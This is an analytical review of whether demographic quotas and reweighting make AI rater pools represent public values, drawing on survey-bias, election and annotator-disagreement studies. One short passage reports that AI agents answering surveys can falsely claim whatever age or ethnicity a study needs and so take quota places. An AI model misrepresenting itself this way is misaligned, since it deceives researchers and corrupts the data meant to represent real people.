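Developers might hope to overcome selection by collecting a great many ratings. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, explain why this fails, using an exact formula for the error in a sample's average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answer, and σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population. ρ is the correlation between whether a person answers and what their answer is or would have been. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero, but with volunteers, even a weak correlation matters. For 1,000 raters out of 250 million adults, the square root of (N − n)/n is about 500. On a question that divides the public evenly, σ is 0.5, so a correlation of only 0.0004 between joining the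 pool and favouring an answer produces an error of 10 percentage points.

COVID-19 vaccination in the United States provided an unusually good test because official records showed how many adults had received a first dose. Bradley and colleagues compared these records with three surveys. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey about 75,000 per round, and an Axios-Ipsos poll about 1,000. By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points, the Census survey by 14, and the Axios-Ipsos poll by about 4. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

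Wrong demographic proportions explain part of the Facebook survey's error, because it weighted answers by age and gender but not by race or education. The Census survey weighted by race and education, but its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May.

To separate the effect of weighting from that of recruitment, Bradley and colleagues took one round of answers to the Axios-Ipsos poll and weighted them only by age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period, so better recruitment accounts for most of the difference. Ipsos invites people at randomly chosen postal addresses to join its panel and lends tablets to those without internet access. A small sample was not itself an advantage, because two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the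 official figure.

Vaccination is a behavior, but an attitude that influences it can also influence people's values. People who distrust official institutions, for example, may be less likely to get vaccinated or to answer a government survey. If they also avoid rating work, a pool will under-represent their views on how a chatbot should treat official advice, even if it matches the census on every listed trait. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter also cite research showing that crowdworkers spend more time at home and more time alone than the public does. Few developers would think to set a quota for time spent alone.

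### People who claim to belong to a group

Some raters who fill a quota may not belong to the group. Recruiters usually rely on what people report about themselves, and in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) warn that raters sometimes give false information. In paid studies, people can earn more by falsely claiming a rare trait if it qualifies them for more work.

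When a group is small, a few false answers can fill much of its quota with people who don't belong to it. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 volunteers belong to a minority and 3 percent of the other 980 falsely claim to. The recruiter then chooses from 20 real members and about 29 impostors, so nearly 60 percent of the raters who fill the minority's quota will be impostors. The majority's quota is almost unaffected. False answers therefore do little harm to the population claim but can invalidate the group claim.

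AI agents that complete surveys could make this worse, since an agent can report whatever age or ethnicity a study still needs. Demographic quotas do not keep these agents out. Places for small groups are hard to fill and stay open longest, so agents and impostors probably have the most opportunity to take them. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter cite a 2026 comparison of how common such agents are across several online sample providers.

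### Reweighting the raters a developer already has

A developer can correct a pool that has the wrong proportions without recruiting again, by weighting the ratings. Survey researchers routinely weight their samples, but machine-learning researchers typically do not, according to Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter. Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) applies weights by copying ratings. The developer divides each group's share of the population by its share of the pool to get a weight, scales the weights and rounds them to whole numbers, and includes each rating that many times in the training data. For example, if a pool has six raters of type A and three of type B, but the population has equal numbers of each, the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so each type B rating appears twice.

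Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets, each with 15 human judgements of whether it was offensive. They invented two types of rater, who were either 5 to 30 percentage points less likely or 5 to 30 points more likely than the real raters to find a tweet offensive. They then trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on ratings from a balanced pool, two lopsided pools and a lopsided pool corrected by PAIR. They scored each model by the average gap between its predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of real raters who judged it offensive.

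With lopsided pools, this gap widened as the two types of rater moved further apart. With PAIR, it stayed close to the gap for the balanced pool. The results were less clear for hate speech, which was much rarer in the data. PAIR brought no overall improvement there, but it helped on the tweets that divided the real raters most evenly.

The models assigned yes-or-no labels with nearly the same accuracy whichever pool they were trained on. This is expected because a lopsided pool that lowers the share of raters who find a tweet offensive from 80 to 75 percent does not change the majority label. A developer who checks only that label could easily miss the effect of a lopsided pool.

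The simulation was favourable to PAIR because rater type was the only source of systematic differences and the researchers knew everyone's type. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that weighting reduces bias only when the traits used for it correlate with the ratings. Like a quota, PAIR also cannot correct for volunteers who are unusual for their group. If the type B volunteers are unusual, copying their ratings gives their views more influence. Copying also adds no new information. By a standard formula for weighted samples, six ratings with a weight of 1 and three with a weight of 2 provide as much information as about eight equally weighted ratings, even though they fill twelve rows of the dataset.

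Eckman and colleagues recommend identifying the traits that affect both who becomes a rater and how they rate, and then weighting by those traits. But a developer can weight by a trait only if someone has measured how common it is in the population. No American government survey records party, ideology or religion, so Mercer and colleagues had to start from census data and fill in these traits with a statistical model based on other surveys. They also caution that the public's party loyalties change, so a pollster who keeps weighting to old figures could hide a real shift in opinion.

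## How well demographics predict moral and political attitudes

The longest record of how far demographic groups differ in their attitudes comes from American election surveys, which have asked people about their votes and backgrounds since the middle of the last century. A vote is a crude measure of only one attitude, but it is a favourable test for demographic sampling because American parties have courted particular groups for decades.

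### Guessing a vote from five traits

Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, tested how accurately a statistical model can predict people's votes from five demographic traits: age, gender, race, education and income. They used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, for the 18 presidential elections from 1952 to 2020. For each election, they trained the model on four fifths of the respondents who had voted Democratic or Republican, then used it to predict the votes of the remaining fifth.

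They tried logistic regression, which adds up a separate effect for each trait, and random forests, which average the results of many decision trees and can pick up combinations of traits, such as being a young woman without a degree. On average, logistic regression predicted 64.5 percent of votes correctly and random forests 63.9 percent, so looking for combinations didn't help.

Kim and Zilinsky acknowledge that a coin toss, which would get half the votes right, is too low a baseline for a landslide. In 1972, anyone who guessed that every voter had chosen Richard Nixon would have been right about 62 percent of the time. Over the 18 elections, the more popular candidate won an average of about 54 percent of the two-party vote, so knowing five traits improved accuracy by roughly ten percentage points over always guessing that candidate. Adding religion, church attendance, marital status,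 region and several other traits raised the random forests' accuracy to 67.4 percent.

Many political scientists think that American social groups have sorted themselves into opposing parties, which should have made votes easier to predict from demographic traits. Kim and Zilinsky found no significant trend in accuracy and concluded that this sorting has not increased. That conclusion seems too strong, because elections have become closer, and guessing that everyone voted for the more popular candidate is now right less often. That candidate averaged about 56 percent of the two-party vote in the first nine elections and between 52 and 53 percent in the last nine. A model that stayed equally accurate over that period therefore improved on this simple guess by a wider margin. In 2020 the best models were right about 66 percent of the time, although Joe Biden won only 52 percent of the two-party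 vote.

A footnote in the paper supports the same conclusion with another measure, the chance that a model rates a random Republican voter as more likely to vote Republican than a random Democratic voter. This chance rose significantly over the period. Demographic traits therefore probably predict Americans' votes better than they did in the 1950s, though about a third of the guesses are still wrong.

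Party identification, meaning which party people say they belong to or lean towards, is far more informative. With it added to the five traits, accuracy never passed 85 percent before 1992 but has generally been at least 90 percent since 1996. Also adding people's views on policy issues improved accuracy by only half a percentage point on average.

### Large gaps and weak predictions

Some demographic groups vote very differently. *How did we get here* (2023), a chapter from the American non-profit Protect Democracy, argues that race divides American voters more than any other demographic trait. In 2016, 58 percent of White voters and 8 percent of Black voters chose Donald Trump, according to exit polls. The gap between Black and White voters was between 40 and 50 points in almost every type of election from 2006 to 2014. Religion was the second-largest divide. Americans who called religion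 very important to them were roughly 40 points more likely than others to favour Republicans.

The racial gap in voting narrowed in 2024 but remained wide. Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025), in *Behind Trump’s 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, surveyed Americans for the Pew Research Center and used official records to check whether they had voted. The table gives Trump's share of the vote in several groups and, in the last column, an estimate of how much of the variance in people's votes is between groups.

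| Trait | Voted for Trump in 2024 | Between-group share, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 55% of men, 46% of women | 1% |
| College degree | 56% of voters without one, 41% of voters with one | 2% |
| Religious services | 64% of those who attend at least monthly, 43% of others | 4% |
| Race or ethnicity | 55% of White, 48% of Hispanic, 40% of Asian and 15% of Black voters | 7% |
| Party, including people who lean towards one | 92% of Republicans, at most 6% of Democrats | 74% |

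The estimate for race uses the sizes of the four groups in the survey sample described in *Racial/Ethnic and Socioeconomic Status Differences in Voting Behavior in the 2024 Presidential Election*. The estimate for party assumes that the two sides are the same size.

The between-group share is only 7 percent, despite a 40-point gap between Black and White voters, because Black voters are a small part of the electorate and White voters, the largest group, split fairly evenly. If someone guessed that every voter chose the candidate most of their racial group preferred, they would be right for 83 percent of Black voters, but only 55 percent of White voters and 51 percent of Hispanic voters. Overall, they would be right about 58 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if they guessed Trump for everyone.

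Reporting the same differences as odds ratios can make them look even more decisive. In the 2024 election survey, Black Americans' odds of voting for Kamala Harris were about nine times those of White Americans with similar education, income, religion and other traits. That ratio compares two groups, but it does not measure how well race predicts the votes of the whole public, because most of the public is White and White voters are nearly evenly divided.

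Maps of election results also make the connection between demographics and votes look stronger than it is for individuals. Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025), in *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, modeled individual votes and county results separately. For individuals, they used the same five traits as Kim and Zilinsky plus the type of area where a person lived. This reduced the typical error by 6.9 percent compared with predicting the average vote for everyone, which means the six traits accounted for about 13 percent of the variance in votes. Their richest model of individuals, which included traits such as religion, occupation and region, accounted for about a third of the variance. For counties, traits similar to the original six accounted for more than half.

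The county model implied that turning every high-school graduate into a college graduate would have cut the Republican share of the 2020 vote by 73 percentage points, while the model of individuals implied a cut of 22 points. The county estimate is larger because graduates cluster in places that differ from others in many ways, and it includes the effects of all those differences in the effect of education. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy. A developer who recruits raters from a conservative region and assumes they are conservative makes a version of the same mistake.

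How well a few raters can stand for their group depends largely on how evenly the group is split. If a developer picked five Black voters from the 2024 election at random, there would be a 96 percent chance that most of them had backed Harris, as most Black voters did. With five Hispanic voters, the chance that most had backed the group's preferred candidate would be only slightly better than 50 percent. So a few raters can reliably reflect the majority view in one group but not in another, even on the same question. To know whether they do, the developer needs to know roughly how the group divides, which makes the five raters less necessary.

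People who vote alike may also hold quite different values, because they have only two major candidates to choose from. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, Harris won 98 percent of liberals and 90 percent of conservatives and moderates. A group that mostly votes the same way could still be divided on many of the questions people ask a chatbot.

Leaving out a group can bias a sample's results even when demographics only weakly predict individuals' attitudes. In a sample of only White voters, Trump's support would have been 55 percent, about five points too high. Some traits also predict attitudes better in one group than in another. White voters without a degree were about 20 points more likely to support Trump than White graduates, while Hartig and colleagues found no meaningful difference by education among Black voters. A quota on education therefore corrects more of the error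 if the recruiter also takes race into account.

### Group patterns that do not last

Political strategists have often tried to forecast elections from demographic trends. They reason that if young people and ethnic minorities favour one party and their numbers are growing, that party should gain. Calvo and colleagues tested this reasoning on past elections by fitting a model to the votes in one election, then applying it to the people who voted in the next. This meant they knew exactly how the electorate's make-up had changed, which a real forecaster would not. The forecasts could go wrong only because groups voted differently from before.

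Even so, the forecasts' typical error was 22 percent larger than the error from predicting a 50–50 result every time. The forecasts were about as accurate as assuming that the last result would repeat. Adding more traits improved the model's fit to the election it was built on but did not improve its forecasts.

One reason is that demographics change slowly, so the model usually predicted only a small shift. But the groups' preferences also changed. For people with the same traits, the model's predictions from one election and the next correlated at 0.82, falling to 0.72 for elections 20 years apart. Calvo and colleagues repeated the analysis with views on issues such as welfare, labour and the military. If anything, demographics had a less stable relationship with these views than with votes. Ratings from a demographically matched pool can therefore go out of date even if the population's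 make-up hardly changes.

That study's data end in 2020, but the 2024 election provides another example. Trump's share of the Hispanic vote rose from 36 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2024. In *Trump built his support in 2024*, Soler and Schaffner use a survey of 60,000 Americans and also describe a broad shift across racial, religious and generational lines. A forecast based on how each group voted in 2020 would have missed this shift.

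Hartig and colleagues found that most of the Hispanic shift came from changes in who voted. Hispanic Americans who voted in 2020 but not in 2024 had favoured Biden by 69 to 31 percent. Those who voted in 2024 but not in 2020 favoured Trump by 60 to 37 percent. The average for a group's voters can therefore move 12 points mainly because different members vote. Similarly, when volunteers fill a demographic quota, their average can depend on which members of the group volunteer, and there is no official record of those who did not.

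### Values across ethnic groups and countries

Votes in one country may be a poor guide to moral values or to the rest of the world. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) uses answers from people in 76 countries to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, collected between 1981 and 2008, on subjects such as religion, family, work and politics. It identifies people's ethnic group by language in some countries and by race in others, depending on which best matched existing classifications. In Zambia, for example, almost everyone is Black but people speak 18 languages.

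For each question, they calculated

between-group share = (D − D_w) / D

D is the chance that two people drawn at random from a country give different answers, and D_w is the average chance for two people from the same ethnic group. For a yes-or-no question, (D − D_w)/D equals the between-group share of variance.

On average, only about 1.2 percent of the variation in answers lay between ethnic groups. The share was between 1 and 1.7 percent for every category of question, including religion and morals. Two people from the same country gave different answers about 53 percent of the time, and two people from the same ethnic group did so about 52 percent of the time. When Desmet and colleagues treated countries as the groups, the share of variation between groups was 7.4 percent. A developer who wants to cover the world's range of values would therefore probably gain more from recruiting in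 many countries than from matching ethnic groups within one. In the version they published in 2017, Desmet and colleagues again concluded that answers vary far more within ethnic groups than between them.

Ethnicity made a detectable difference on 43 percent of questions, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance, but the differences were small. Age, sex, education and income together explained an average of 2.7 percent of the variation in answers, and adding ethnicity raised this to 4.1 percent. By the variance formula for quotas, matching a random sample of 100 people on all five traits would improve its precision about as much as adding four more people.

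These figures could understate the differences between groups. When a question has several possible answers, the index can be low even if the two groups have no answers in common. For example, if half of one group chooses answer A and half B, while the other group divides equally between C and D, the index is only 0.33. But this can't explain the main result, because the average was also about 1 percent for yes-or-no questions. Careless answers also lower the index, because they count as disagreement within groups. If they made up half of all the variation, the true share would be twice as high, but still under 3 percent.

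Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how people rank general values, such as independence or obedience to social rules. They used data from students and teachers in 67 countries, and from representative samples in 19 European countries and in 62 countries in the World Values Survey. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important. Conformity was the only value on which countries differed in ways that suggested a shared national culture. Desmet and colleagues describe their own results as consistent with these.

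The between-group share of variation can be low because people across countries agree or because members of the same group disagree, so a developer should also look at the spread of answers. If nearly everyone holds a value, a rater pool can represent it without a quota, but a quota doesn't settle which members to follow when a group is divided. People who agree on general values may still disagree about particular cases. For example, two people who both value relationships may differ over whether a chatbot should encourage someone to leave a marriage.

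Small differences between groups can have large consequences. Desmet and colleagues found that civil war was more common in countries where ethnicity predicted values more strongly, even though it predicted them only weakly in every country. This is a correlation, and the countries may differ in other ways, but it is a reason not to dismiss a group difference because it accounts for only 1 or 2 percent of the variation.

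Small differences can also add up over many questions. Suppose two equally large groups answer 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, with 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other answering yes to each. Group membership explains only 1 percent of the variation on any single question. Yet someone who saw a person's answers to all 100 could guess their group correctly about 84 percent of the time, so the two groups have recognisably different outlooks. A model trained on thousands of ratings could in principle learn such a difference, which makes the case for demographic sampling stronger than the typical figure for a single question suggests.

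### Where demographics end and attitudes begin

How well demographics predict American votes depends largely on whether party counts as a demographic trait, and researchers disagree about that. Benadè and colleagues counted both party and religion as demographic traits when they tested ways of stratifying a citizens' panel. Calvo and colleagues declined to use party to predict votes and treated it as another outcome to predict from demographics.

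A useful distinction is between traits people can change by changing their minds, such as party, and traits they can't, such as age. Someone who changes their view of welfare may well change party. Political scientists have long argued over whether party shapes political views or views shape the choice of party. In the traditional account, which Protect Democracy summarises, people pick up a party from their parents and then interpret politics through it. In a rival account, people compare the parties' policies and performance and choose accordingly. Calvo and colleagues cite evidence of influence in both directions. Either way, party is so closely tied to political attitudes that a quota for Republicans and Democrats is close to an attitude quota, which fixes how many raters hold each view.

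Religion is harder to classify as a demographic trait or an attitude. As with ethnicity, many people are born into a religion, and others may treat them as members regardless of their beliefs. But people can leave a religion, or stop attending services, because they no longer accept its teachings. A quota for Catholics is more clearly demographic than a quota for people who say religion is very important in their lives, which selects directly for an attitude.

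The choice of religious categories also affects the size of the voting gap. In 2024, Trump won 81 percent of White evangelical Protestants and 28 percent of voters with no religion. This 53-point gap was wider than the one between Black and White voters. Dividing voters only by whether they attend services at least once a month gives a gap of 21 points. Large gaps between certain religious groups don't make most voters easy to predict. When Kim and Zilinsky added religion, church attendance and several other traits to their original five, average accuracy rose by just 3.5 points.

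Even if religion predicts attitudes poorly, it should be included out of fairness to religious minorities and because their members can notice insults that outsiders miss. Party is more useful for making a pool's political opinions match the public's. But the fact that party predicts votes does not show that it would predict views on matters outside party politics, such as whether a chatbot should be blunt with someone who is grieving. A developer also could not use the same party categories in every country.

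Even when a demographic trait is undisputed, recording it doesn't show how much it matters to the person. Kim and Zilinsky note that their data record which groups people belong to but not how strongly they identify with those groups. Two women can count the same toward a quota even if only one of them thinks her sex is relevant to politics. Measuring strength of identity might improve prediction, but using it to choose raters would again mean selecting people partly by their attitudes.

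### Views that nobody asked about

Every figure for the between-group share depends on which questions the researchers asked. To avoid choosing questions that suited their argument, Desmet and colleagues began with every question that the designers of the World Values Survey classed as being about values, norms or attitudes. They then removed 74 questions about circumstances specific to one country. That made the countries easier to compare, but neighbouring ethnic groups may disagree most about local matters, such as which language a school should use or who owns a piece of land.

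Surveys also miss some members of the groups they describe. Hartig and colleagues' figures for Asian voters represent only those who speak English. A demographic quota of raters filled in English would also leave out Asian Americans who speak little English, and they might have different views on how a chatbot should translate or what it should assume about its users.

Asking the same question repeatedly may not reveal whether opinions have changed. Some surveys ask whether the government should do more or less than it does now, and Calvo and colleagues note that the answers depend on current policy. Someone who always wants the same level of welfare spending may answer "more" after a cut and "less" after an increase. Two groups that want different policies could also give the same answer if they have different ideas of what the government does now.

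Chatbots raise questions that older surveys could not have covered. The World Values Survey data that Desmet and colleagues used end in 2008, years before most people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation. A group might be nearly unanimous about how a chatbot should discuss its dead, its sacred texts or a massacre in its past, without any survey having recorded this. Mansbridge's argument about interests not yet put into words applies here, and the low between-group shares do not refute it.

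Letting members of the group write some of the questions would help uncover such views. The Collective Constitutional AI project did this, but its published results do not break down votes by demographic group, so readers cannot tell whether members of any one group voted alike on a statement and differently from everyone else.

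## How much of the disagreement between raters follows demographic lines

Raters answer narrower questions than voters or survey participants do, such as whether a comment is offensive. They often disagree, and a demographic quota can make a pool's ratings more accurate only if some of that disagreement is between the groups the quota counts. Researchers can measure how much of the disagreement is between groups because several public datasets list each rater's score for each text, along with the rater's age, sex, race and education.

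### Separating the rater from the text

Ratings vary partly because some texts are worse than others and partly because people judge the same text differently. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, separated these causes in ten datasets with a regression of this form:

rating = overall average + text effect + effects of the rater's traits + remainder

The text effect is one number per text, such as how offensive raters generally find it. Each trait effect is also one number, which the regression adds to every rating from people with that trait. The remainder is the part of each rating that the text and trait effects don't explain.

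In the paper's results table, raters' traits accounted for between 0.5 and 10.6 percent of the variance in ratings. The paper's prose gives the lower end as 1.4 percent, which leaves out one dataset rated by volunteers. These percentages understate how much the traits contribute to disagreement, because total variance includes the differences between texts. If every rater gives a death threat a 5 and a recipe a 1, the ratings vary but the raters agree. The last column below shows the traits' share of the variance that remains after the text effect is removed.

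| What raters judged | Rater traits in the data | Share of all variance | Share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media posts | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 14.0% |
| Whether behaviour is socially acceptable | Demographics | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| Irony, in five countries | Demographics | 9.1% | 11.3% |
| Toxicity of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 10.4% |
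| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Social bias in posts | Demographics | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Toxicity of tweets, rated by volunteers | Demographics | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Whether behaviour is acceptable, rated by volunteers | Demographics | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Even after this correction, at least 85 percent of the disagreement about a given text is between people the regression treats as alike. Three of the datasets also record attitudes, so their figures are not purely demographic.

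Hu and Collier ran a similar regression on Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election and explained 72 percent of the variance. They suggest that political polarisation makes votes easier to predict than ratings. But their regression also used people's attitudes and behaviour, and Calvo and colleagues explained only about 13 percent of the variance in votes with six mostly demographic traits. Most of the gap in explained variance between votes and ratings therefore probably comes from the data on attitudes.

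*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of eight datasets, which similarly found that age, gender, location, income, political leaning and education together explained only a limited part of the variation between raters.

### Predicting one rater from a group average

Assuming that a particular woman will rate a comment the way the average woman does is another case of the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group averages help predict individuals' ratings of toxic content. They started with a model that predicts each rater's labels separately, then added layers specific to each demographic group. These layers should have captured any rating habits that members of a group shared, but they did not significantly improve the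 predictions.

Those layers did not cover combinations of traits, such as being an older Black woman. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore gave a model each rater's full profile of age, gender, race and education. They trained Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. One version received only the text, another the text and the profile, and a third the text and an ID number for the rater.

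Demographic profiles improved the model's predictions when it had already seen other ratings by the same people. Identification numbers improved them much more, and adding profiles to the numbers made no further difference. For people the model had never seen, profiles gave almost no improvement over the text alone. If the model had learned how older Black women tend to rate, for example, profiles should have helped it predict the ratings of an older Black woman it had not seen before.

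To find out what the model had learned instead, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters whose profile was unique in the test data with raters who shared a profile with many others. Most of the improvement was for raters with unique profiles. If only one rater is an Asian woman in her early sixties with a graduate degree, the model can use that description to identify her. It then learns her individual rating habits, which may not help it predict how other Asian women rate.

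A model may fail to learn real group patterns because it has too little data. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by measuring how often raters agree in POPQUORN (ratings by Americans), DICES (safety ratings of chatbot conversations) and D3CODE (offensiveness ratings from 21 countries). Two raters of the same text agreed 63 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. Raters from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than raters from different groups.

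No single trait explained more than 1.7 percent of the disagreement between raters about the same text in DICES, 2.6 percent in POPQUORN or 6.2 percent in D3CODE. In a random sample of 100 raters, setting a quota on a trait that explains 2.6 percent of the disagreement would help about as much as adding three raters.

### Significant differences that predict little

Some researchers have found clear demographic differences. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, built the POPQUORN dataset with raters matched to the US population on sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). After allowing for differences between comments, Black raters scored them about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults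 did. Scores did not differ significantly between men and women or between education levels.

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. With enough ratings, even a tiny difference is significant. Suppose Black raters make up 12 percent of a pool and score comments 0.29 points higher on average than everyone else, while ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of 1 point. Race then accounts for less than 1 percent of the disagreement. Collecting more ratings would make the estimate of 0.29 more certain, but it wouldn't make the next Black rater's score easier to predict.

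The differences in POPQUORN are also less certain than they appear. The regression accounts for which comment was rated but otherwise treats the 13,036 ratings as independent, even though they come from only 262 people, some of whom are stricter than others. If personal strictness accounted for a tenth of the variance, the true margins of error would be about 2.4 times as wide as reported. The estimated gap between Black and Asian raters would then fall from 4.1 to 1.7 times its standard error, below the usual threshold for significance.

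Differences between groups may also reflect how people use a rating scale. Pei and Jurgens found that Black raters judged the same comments to be more offensive and the same emails to be more polite. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) combined these data with ratings of how intimate tweets were. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters were above the overall average by 0.052 for offensiveness, 0.028 for politeness and 0.048 for intimacy. People who gave slightly higher scores to everything would produce this pattern whatever their values. If that explains the difference, asking raters which of two answers is better would remove much of it, because a habit of scoring high raises both answers equally.

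Disagreement between raters can follow political outlook more than demographic traits, though the evidence from election content is thin. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 34 American crowdworkers to label 1,000 posts about the 2024 presidential election. The strongest association was between raters' ideology and the label "speculation", which meant unverified political claims, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no label, the square of V is the share of variance that lies between groups, so differences between ideological groups made up about 7 percent of the variance in that label. The associations with education and area of residence were at most about 0.15, or 2 percent of the variance.

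Centrists used the "speculation" label most, so the division over it was not simply between left and right. Only three raters were Republicans and only one was very conservative, so the results for the "very conservative" category reflect one person's habits. As in POPQUORN, the test treated about 3,000 labels as though each came from a different person.

### When a profile improves predictions

The best-known evidence that raters' backgrounds do predict their ratings comes from *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023). They used the large toxicity dataset at the top of the table, in which each text has about five ratings, and measured their model's average error in predicting each rater's score on a scale from 0 to 4.

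| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Demographics and survey answers each reduced the error by about 10 percent, and together they reduced it by 22 percent. The survey asked which kinds of website people used, whether they had seen or received toxic comments, and whether they considered such comments a problem.

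Part of the conflict with Hu and Collier comes from comparing different measures. Variance is a squared quantity, so a 10 percent cut in typical error is a cut of roughly 19 percent in squared error. Hu and Collier's regression explained about 14 percent of the disagreement in the same dataset, so the two results are fairly close. The "demographics" in the model also included political stance and how important religion was to the rater, which are close to attitudes.

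The 22 percent reduction is harder to reconcile, because it corresponds to a reduction of about 39 percent in squared error. The model may have recognised individual raters. More than 91 percent of the complete profiles fitted only one person, and Fleisig and colleagues divided the data by text, so the same person could appear in both training and testing. But identification numbers made their model slightly worse, raising the error to 0.92, whereas they greatly improved Orlikowski and colleagues' model. Fleisig and colleagues think their model made better use of descriptions in words than of numbers. That could explain the difference, but not whether the model learned about groups or about individual raters.

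Chance variation in training is another possible explanation. Giving the model only the text and the rater's gender raised its error from 0.88 to 1.0. Adding uninformative data should do little harm, but this increase was larger than the improvement from adding a full demographic profile, which suggests that results could vary a good deal between training runs. Orlikowski and colleagues trained each of their main versions 30 times to average out such variation.

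*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) also reports success with demographic information. Its model uses the rater's traits to help choose which of several small networks predict the rating. The model did especially well on datasets where raters disagreed most, and on toxicity it beat every rival model for every demographic group. It did worse on DICES, where demographics predicted ratings only weakly.

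However, this model also learned a separate representation of each rater, and 40 to 92 percent of raters, depending on the dataset, appeared in both training and testing. One of the models it was compared with received the same kinds of information. The comparison therefore shows that the new design uses this information better, but not how much of the improvement comes from demographics.

### Small on average, large on particular texts

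A single average for each group can hide large differences over particular texts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues divide a judgement into parts, which a slightly expanded version of their formula makes clearer:

rating = c + Δ + γ + ε

Here c is the average rating of the text, Δ is how much higher or lower a group rates texts in general, γ is the group's additional reaction to this text, and ε is everything specific to the individual. Hu and Collier's regression measures only Δ and treats γ as unexplained.

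Suppose a pool rates 1,000 texts, 20 of which insult a religious minority that makes up a tenth of the raters. Each insult is called offensive by 80 percent of the minority and 30 percent of everyone else, and the two groups don't differ on the other 980 texts. Group membership then accounts for about 10 percent of the disagreement over the 20 insults, but only about 0.2 percent when averaged over all 1,000 texts. In a regression like Hu and Collier's, it would explain less than a hundredth of 1 percent of the variance, because across all the texts the minority calls a text offensive only one percentage point more often than others do.

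Even for the insults themselves, group membership explains only 10 percent of the variance in ratings, because the minority is a small part of the whole, as Black voters were in the 2024 election. A 50-point gap in opinion still matters to the minority, so a low share of variance is weak evidence that a developer can leave a group out.

Some evidence suggests that real ratings follow this pattern. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research suggesting that identity affects ratings most when it matches the content, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. In D3CODE, Japanese raters were generally less likely than others to call a text offensive. Yet one Japanese rater found a text on a historically sensitive topic offensive when most raters did not, and a model that reasoned about the rater's background predicted this correctly. One rater's response cannot show how Japanese people in general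 would react. Across all the texts, even the best models identified the direction of such unusual group reactions less than 4 percentage points more often than chance.

Fleisig and colleagues built their system around this kind of disagreement. It uses a second model to predict which group a text targets, then predicts how raters from that group will judge the text. This reduced the error in predicting the targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. The predicted targets exactly matched a human's list for 58 percent of texts and partly matched it for 81 percent. But simple rules about targets can mislead. For example, most non-binary raters in Amin and colleagues' study objected to an insult aimed at men.

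Some disagreements between raters may come from differences in knowledge rather than values. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters were less likely to call text in African-American English offensive after learning that it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. Better instructions might remove that kind of disagreement, but not a disagreement about values, such as whether a joke about scripture is acceptable.

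Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared groups text by text, so their ceiling of 6.2 percent should include groups' reactions to particular texts (γ) as well as Δ. Those reactions therefore cannot be both large and common in the datasets they examined. But the ceiling is an average, so it is weak evidence about the few texts that concern a small group most.

Finding those texts requires many raters from the group. DICES has unusually many ratings per text, with 123 people rating each of 350 conversations, but they are spread across 48 combinations of demographic traits, or fewer than three people per combination on average. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) estimates how race and gender combine to affect their ratings. For Latinx raters in the "other" gender category, one version of the analysis puts the additional effect at −0.02, with plausible values from −3.8 to 3.1.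 The data evidently contain almost no information about whether these raters differ from anyone else, so failing to find an effect is not evidence that they agree with the majority.

### How noise hides group differences

A tired rater may click the wrong score or give a different answer to the same question the next day. Like careless survey answers, these accidents count as disagreement within groups and lower the share that any trait can explain:

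measured share = true share × reliability

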